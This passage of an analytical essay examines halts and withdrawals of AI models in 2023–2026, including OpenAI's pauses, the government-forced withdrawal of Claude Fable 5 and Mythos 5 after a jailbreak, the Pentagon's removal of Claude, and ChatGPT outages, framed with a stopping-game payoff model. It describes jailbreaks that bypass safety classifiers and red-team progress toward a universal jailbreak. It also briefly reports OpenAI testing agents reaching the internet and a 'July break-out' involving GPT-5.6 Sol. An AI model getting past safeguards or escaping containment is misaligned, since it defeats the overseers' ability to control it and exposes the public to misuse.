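One explanation is that a competitor can't gain much ground in two weeks. If l is only 0.5, pausing alone gives a payoff of 0.5, which is better than continuing. The rival's gain (g) would be small for the same reason, so OpenAI would also have done better to pause if Anthropic paused. The game is therefore harmony for a pause this short.

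OpenAI may also have been protecting itself. Another serious incident could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and more resignations, and would have hurt OpenAI far more than Anthropic. If so, the pauses were repairs to its own operations rather than restraint towards competitors. The security work did find real faults, as OpenAI's testing agents could reach the internet through almost every service the company had left connected. But the benefit was limited, since the September incident happened only weeks after the first pause. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

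Both explanations apply best to a short pause after an accident. A developer that paused for six months would give its rivals time to release better models and take its customers, so l and g would both grow, as would the stopping cost. If that cost rises with the square of the time, as in the earlier illustration, a six-month pause is 13 times as long as a two-week one and costs 169 times as much. The repairs might be finished in the first month, and after that the company would be pausing mainly because of a danger it shares with everyone else.

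OpenAI's largest planned run could be a better test, because the company had put it on hold by August 18 and Reuters didn't mention it in its account of the restart in October. If OpenAI kept that run on hold for months while its competitors went ahead with theirs, it would sacrifice much more than it did in either of the short pauses. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check that its models behave as intended.

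## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the withdrawal that the US government forced on Anthropic in June 2026 took away models that customers were already using. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. It had been public for only three days before that, so few people can have come to depend on it.

### From voluntary vetting to an order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

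| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary vetting of AI models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
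| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had set out a gentler arrangement. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement.

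The framework was not due until August 1, so no agreed procedure existed when Anthropic released Fable 5. According to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and a major investor, then reported its finding, and at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order came early that evening, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

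Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, described the order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend to begin talks. The government lifted the controls once the company had trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had found.

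### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said on June 13 that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, which gave access to hacking abilities meant only for Mythos users. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. When Amodei declined, the administration issued the order "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. Officials told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's abilities.

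According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without being threatened, and denied that it had refused to resolve the jailbreak.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing new. Its June 12 statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that no developer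 can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially end new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day.

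Xander Davies, who leads the team of test attackers at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on June 9 that the team had obtained malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days of work, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Davies as claiming "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one, which is consistent with Davies's claim of progress. Amazon's finding looks like a weak reason for a halt, but the institute's results were more worrying, and it was reasonable to fear that somebody would soon unlock the rest of Mythos's abilities.

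In the earlier model's terms, officials were asking Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic thought the danger was small, so it saw almost no first-stop benefit (b1) to offset its stopping cost and the ground it would lose to rivals. Given those beliefs, declining was its best choice. The refusal doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if it had shared the government's fears, or if its rivals had offered to stop too.

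### What users lost

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could fall back on a weaker or older system. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, ran on older models that the order did not affect, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure a model's output), and Opus cost $25. A firm that paid by the token and went back to Opus got a weaker model but halved its bill.

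Firms that had begun building products around Fable 5 wasted some work, though nobody seems to have counted these firms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic could have reliably checked users' nationality in June, its American customers could have kept both models. If developers adopt such checks, a similar order in future might affect only foreigners.

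The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). There seems to be no public record of harm to a patient, and a hospital is unlikely to have rebuilt its procedures around a model in three days. European politicians worried more about the future. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that depends on others' technology could be unplugged overnight.

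If European governments respond by paying for their own models, they will be less exposed to decisions made in Washington. But any future agreement to stop will have to include more developers.

The organisations using Mythos 5 to repair software may have lost the most. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies waited two weeks for the model to return. Other partners waited longer, because access to Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations when Fable 5 came back, according to The Decoder. Bove's description of a return to the earlier status quo therefore fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5.

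Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, who warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of advanced AI, and that the restriction shortened that time further. It is not known how many flaws went unfixed because of the halt. Some partners may have been able to keep using the version of Mythos that Anthropic had given them earlier in the year.

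The loss from slower repairs is also greater when attackers can still use capable models from other companies. In the earlier payoff model, that extra loss belongs in l, the lone stopper's loss, because it would shrink if every comparable model stopped at once.

There are no public figures on how many customers moved to a rival. Consumers had shown in February that they could switch chatbots within days, but that time they were leaving ChatGPT for Claude. In June, the easiest move for a disappointed Fable user was to Opus, another model from the same company.

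### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Together, these figures imply the following:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
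|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.7 billion | |
| April to June | About $11.6 billion | About 145% |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% |

Almost all of the halt fell in the last 18 days of the second quarter. Stocktwits reported that Anthropic had projected revenue of about $10.9 billion for that quarter. The company therefore did better than expected despite the halt, though it might have done even better without it.

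The direct loss was probably small, based on a rough estimate. Anthropic's revenue that quarter averaged about $127 million a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of that, and its users did the same work on Opus at half the price, Anthropic lost about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The one-fifth share is a guess, and Anthropic would have lost less on subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee.

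Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but Fable 5 was available throughout. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several other causes, including disappointing Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and customers' objections to Fable 5's data retention rules. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged in June that this policy "carries real costs". As with OpenAI's monitoring, a lasting safeguard may have cost more than the interruption did.

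Anthropic's planned share sale was probably a bigger concern. Fortune reported that the company had filed confidentially for the sale earlier in June, and Semafor observed that shares would be hard to sell at a valuation near $1 trillion with a key product off the market.

FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, compared its estimates from before the order with new ones on June 18. It kept its median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also lowered the bottom of its 80% range for the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised the bottom of the range to about $720 billion. It later recorded that Anthropic had priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than its median forecast,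 so the halt doesn't seem to have caused a long delay.

These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that investors had more reason to worry about another order than about the 19 days of lost business, because the government had shown it could remove Anthropic's best product from the market in an afternoon.

### Quick pressure with little dependence

Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that three days of access could not have made customers dependent enough to affect company-wide revenue. Yet pressure to restore the models began the night of the withdrawal, when Anthropic said it was working to bring them back as soon as possible. Its staff were in Washington within two days, and Fable 5 returned three weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast on June 18.

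Little of this pressure seems to have come from people who could not work without Fable 5. With a product to sell and a share sale approaching, Anthropic had enough at stake to fight the halt by itself, as Olson's theory of small groups would predict. The government also meant the restriction to be temporary, and Sacks said he wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

The halt's quick end is therefore poor evidence that users depended on the model. It shows that an operator's commercial losses can create pressure to end a halt before dependence has built up. But the halt also ended quickly because the fix was simple, and it might have lasted much longer if no classifier could have dealt with the danger.

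If Fable 5 had been in use for a year, Opus 4.8 would have been a poorer fallback, and hospitals and banks might have joined Anthropic in asking for Fable 5 back.

### Limiting GPT-5.6 before its release

On June 26, two weeks after the order, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to customers the government had approved. The Trump administration had requested this limit, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI described the limit as temporary.

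A limited release is neither a pause nor a halt, because the developer has finished training the model but the public hasn't started using it. For most customers, the effect was similar to a pause, since they kept GPT-5.5 and waited for an improvement. The delay still hurt OpenAI, which had fewer customers to charge, and companies without government approval, which had to wait while approved competitors used the better model.

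The June executive order was aimed at this early stage. If its framework had been ready, officials could have had Fable 5 for up to 30 days before Anthropic gave it to other partners, and they would have made any demand for stronger safeguards before customers had the model. But early testing does not find every flaw. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's institute and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon still reported its jailbreak two days after the launch.

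Limiting who can buy a model also doesn't restrict what it does inside its developer's laboratory, and GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the July break-out at OpenAI.

### What the halt did for safety

For 19 days, no member of the public could misuse Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are right, this did almost nothing to stop the activity in Amazon's report, because anyone could do the same things with weaker models. The halt may have done more to prevent the kind of hacking that only Mythos made possible. The size of that benefit depends on how likely it was that somebody would have broken through the remaining safeguards in those 19 days, which nobody has estimated. Nolan cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but no supporting evidence is public.

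The changes Anthropic made to get the model back may matter more. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on new ability.

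Anthropic could have done all this while Fable 5 was running. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access itself. The order therefore improved safety mainly by giving the government leverage. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to argue that weaknesses in the old ones justified a shutdown. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

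No rival is known to have switched off a model in response, and the government did not ask any to. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol because the government asked it to, not because Anthropic had stopped. The episode therefore doesn't show whether one company's halt would persuade another to follow.

The two sides disagreed about the value of stopping one company's models because they disagreed about whether other models could do the same damage. If weaker models could, as Anthropic argued about Amazon's finding, the danger was a weakest-link risk and switching off Fable 5 alone achieved very little. If no other model matched Mythos, as officials believed, Anthropic could remove the danger alone, but only until a rival released an equally capable model.

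## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to stop using them. This was a halt by one very large user, not by the developer. It took about seven months, during which the military used Claude in a war.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

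The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, to build AI into its work. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

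That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the two exceptions concerned "high-level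 usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military faces uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat may have been a bargaining move, but it suggests that Hegseth expected the military to lose something without Claude. Anthropic refused on February 26.

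### The order and the court cases

Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

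In a March 5 memo, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later appeals court opinion, dates the memo to March 6.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

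The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, sided with the department. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld that designation two to one. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

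On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

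The lawsuits did not force the military to keep Claude. Lin (2026) stated in the March order that the department could still change suppliers if it did so lawfully.

### Why the military needed months

Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built and which runs on Amazon's cloud. Maven combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, as retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan explained to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

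The Pentagon also had no obvious replacement at first. In early March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that until recently Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

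Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The swap is quick only once the department has an approved replacement. Before the military can use a new Claude model in operations, the department and outside cloud companies test its security and behaviour, and other developers' models presumably need similar checks. Anthropic's top secret clearance took 18 months of vetting.

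On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Officials don't seem to have published a cost estimate.

Civilian agencies stopped much faster. The dates below come from the California court's order and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

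| User | When it stopped using Claude |
|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Immediately after Trump's order |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | March 3 |
| Treasury | By the end of the week of March 2 |
| Military, Maven system | "Months" before September 10 |
| Military, all classified systems | About 90% moved by September 10, the rest due by the end of the month |

The civilian agencies probably used Claude mostly as a general assistant that their staff could do without. Some found out what they would lose only while they were removing it. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" when it was already cutting off their access.

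The gap between a few days and seven months suggests how much more the military depended on Claude. Trump's six-month deadline is weaker evidence, because he announced a round number on the day of the order, more than two weeks before Stanley gave his estimate. The time the department took is a better measure, though it also reflects the demands of a war and the number of staff assigned to the work. More important uses of Claude were not necessarily harder to move, since Maven was one of the most important but moved before some of the others.

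The department may also have missed its deadline. Counted from March 5, the 180 days ended on September 1, when some classified work was still running on Claude. But officials may have been counting from a later date. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until September 1, and described this as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline. By early October, the department was saying it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

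### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began striking Iran the weekend after Trump's order. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in the strikes, and Stanley's mid-March estimate referred to Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude was running inside Maven, which was helping the military find targets and rank them in real time.

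Defence technology companies were dropping Claude during the same days. They had good reason to hurry, because keeping it put their military contracts at risk. Commanders kept it longer because they needed it more urgently as a targeting tool and could not replace it as easily.

The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newer models. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, news reports cited by the California court indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that some officials thought the government would lose a lot by doing without Anthropic's best model.

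### The stopping cost without the safety benefit

The department wanted to leave Anthropic because of a contract dispute and its distrust of the company, not because it thought Claude endangered both the department and its rivals. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. The case is therefore evidence about the downsides of stopping, but not about the safety benefit. Replacing Claude didn't address Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons and surveillance either, since the department wanted models it could use for any lawful purpose.

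In this case, the stopping cost (c) from the earlier payoff model included weaker defence as well as money. If the military had cut Claude off on February 27, analysts would have lost part of their main intelligence tool just before a war. Some of that harm counts toward the lone stopper's loss (l), because it would have come from an enemy that was still fighting.

Between two military rivals, such as the United States and China, the rival's gain (g) could also be large. A side that kept its AI after the other had switched off might find targets faster, which in a crisis could matter more than losing customers. In the worked example, if g rises from 3 to 6, the game stops being an assurance game at a stopping cost of 2 rather than 5. Even a stopping cost of 3 for each side would then make it a prisoner's dilemma.

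The Pentagon avoided most of this loss because it could switch to other American models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, at the end of August. On the classified side, Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the department's side of the dispute, so he had reason to praise the replacements. If he was right, the state's lasting loss was close to zero, and most of the loss fell on particular units during the switch.

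A model's usefulness also depends on the software around it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal rather than its models, because it didn't let users build AI agents or connect the models to their email. A unit that had built Claude into its daily work would need to rebuild connections like these before a replacement was as useful.

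In some ways, this was an easy halt, because the department's leaders wanted it, several competitors were eager to supply a replacement, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. It still took about seven months. But nobody thought Claude was about to cause a disaster, and the department might have moved much faster in an emergency.

A joint halt by the United States and China would probably be more disruptive than the Pentagon's experience suggests. If it also covered ChatGPT and Grok, the U.S. military would have to fall back on weaker software and human analysts.

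The operator also stood to lose revenue. Anthropic argued that the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The military's own contract was worth at most $200 million, so much of the loss would have come from contractors and other customers leaving.

### Copies that the developer cannot switch off

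Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that this was impossible, and the government did not rebut it. Once a model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from the public within hours in June, but it could not have withdrawn the copies of Claude in classified systems. Only the military and its contractors could have done that, so armed forces could keep running their own copies during a joint halt by AI companies.

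### What a phase-out saves and what it risks

A phase-out gives users time to find substitutes while the old system is still running. In the earlier illustration of how losses change with time, a sudden halt caused a total loss of 20 units while users found substitutes. If users had six months' notice and found substitutes at the same pace, only about 5% would still lack one on the day of the halt, and the total loss would fall to about 1 unit.

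Six months' notice would also change the game for rivals. A sudden halt began at the edge of deadlock, but a halt with notice would bring a loss of only 0.5 a month from the first day, well within the range of an assurance game.

The disadvantage is that the danger continues for six more months. In that example, halting at once brought each side a net gain of 100 over a year, while halting after six months' notice would bring only 59. The phase-out is better only if a month of safety is worth less than about 3.2, and the example assumes it is worth 10.

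A phase-out was clearly sensible for the Pentagon, which saw no shared danger in Claude. It would be harder to justify for a system dangerous enough to need a halt, unless the alternative was no halt at all. Advance notice also gives opponents of a halt time to get it cancelled. Anthropic spent the six months fighting the designation in court and won one of its two cases, but the removal went ahead.

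## Three short interruptions of ChatGPT

Unlike the Pentagon, which had months to replace Claude, ChatGPT users have several times lost the service, or a favourite version of it, without warning. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, technical faults have taken it offline for hours at a time, and in August 2025 OpenAI removed a popular model, GPT-4o, from the app. Nobody in these cases was trying to get a rival to stop, so they show, almost in isolation, what users lose when an AI system is halted.

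### Italy's four-week block

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, only four months after its release. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, then restored access on April 28 after addressing the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made the first estimate of the damage in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with Austrians and French people. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the interruption and then recovered.

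The 50% refers to releases, which are finished software versions published for others to install. On a given day, only 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. That is roughly 23 missing releases among some 960 Italian programmers. A fall of anywhere between about 10% and 90% would fit the data. Total activity on GitHub did not fall, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

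Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches about VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. The number of people using Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose about 9% that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time setting up such tools and recovered once the tools worked.

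Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found much less disruption. It covered more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on output over the first four working days, though Italians resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and requests).

Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's mistakes had probably been slowing them down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Models have improved so much since then that losing access would be unlikely to help beginners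 in the same way today.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal through the whole block and the month after it. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposals to merge code. By this measure, Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block, which over four weeks adds up to a little more than one working day per programmer. The weekly estimates, measured against the last week before the block, were uneven:

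| Week | Change in Italian output |
|---|---|
| First week of block | −7.9% |
| Second | −2.9% |
| Third | −0.7% |
| Fourth | −7.4% |
| First week after access returned | −1.3% |

The first three weeks fit the idea that a halt is most disruptive at the start, but the fourth does not. Italy had a public holiday on the Tuesday of that week, and some people may have taken the Monday off too, which the study's adjustment for official working days would miss. Alternatively, programmers may have reached work they had been putting off until ChatGPT came back. The fourth-week figure is only weakly significant, so it could also be due to chance.

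The two research teams disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that the quarter of programmers newest to GitHub produced 15.2% less during the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended. They suggest that the earlier study covered too few days to detect this. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because the overall fall in their data was largest in the first week. The teams also defined beginners differently, and Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a programmer produced anything on a given day, not how much. Neither of the two later papers supports an overall loss near 50%.

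### Outages that last hours

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used outages, which are unplanned halts, to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. They identified eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

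Two articles from the researchers' university give different figures for the fall in trading volume. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at about 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6%.

Chong reports that trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began. Investors were probably using ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders, so they could at first act on what they had already learned. On a scale of hours, the disruption therefore started small and grew.

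The fall in trading shows that people were using ChatGPT, but not whether, or how much, they lost without it. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied amateur investors during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Their trading volume fell by 5.6%, but share prices also swung about 9% less and trading became slightly cheaper. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas, so they overreact together. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that using ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run.

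An outage now interrupts many more people, because ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 700 million by mid-2025. But users also have more alternatives. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions use several competing models, so the fear that one model's failure could shut down the market is "unwarranted."

There seem to be no comparable measurements of what users lost in the outages of 2025 and 2026, so it isn't clear whether the loss per user has grown. A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025 and separates failures of one provider from failures of several. But LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes that paper as a study of how share prices react to news, not of what users lose.

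### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Users had a newer model in the same app throughout, so most of them could still do the same tasks.

Many of them missed GPT-4o's manner. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and reported crying all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the removal and found that 27% expressed a personal attachment, such as companionship. Others had lost a tool they had carefully adapted to their work, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". These posts come from a protest campaign, so they aren't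 evidence of how common such feelings were among all users.

People attached to GPT-4o depended on it in the sense used here, because a more capable model could not quickly replace what they lost. A fallback that can do the same work may therefore not be enough to prevent opposition to a halt.

The protest also contradicts the prediction from Olson's theory that ordinary chatbot users would leave it to companies to object, because each user has little at stake. These users organised themselves and got the model back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the campaign by theme and classed 11% as being about collective action. Posting online takes almost no effort, and the most devoted users had far more at stake than the average one. OpenAI could also restore GPT-4o easily because it had not removed the model as an urgent danger. A government that had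 halted a model for safety would have more reason to refuse.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on February 13, and this removal lasted. By the time of the announcement, the company had changed the personality of newer models in response to the complaints and let users adjust how warm the replies were. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still build on it after that.

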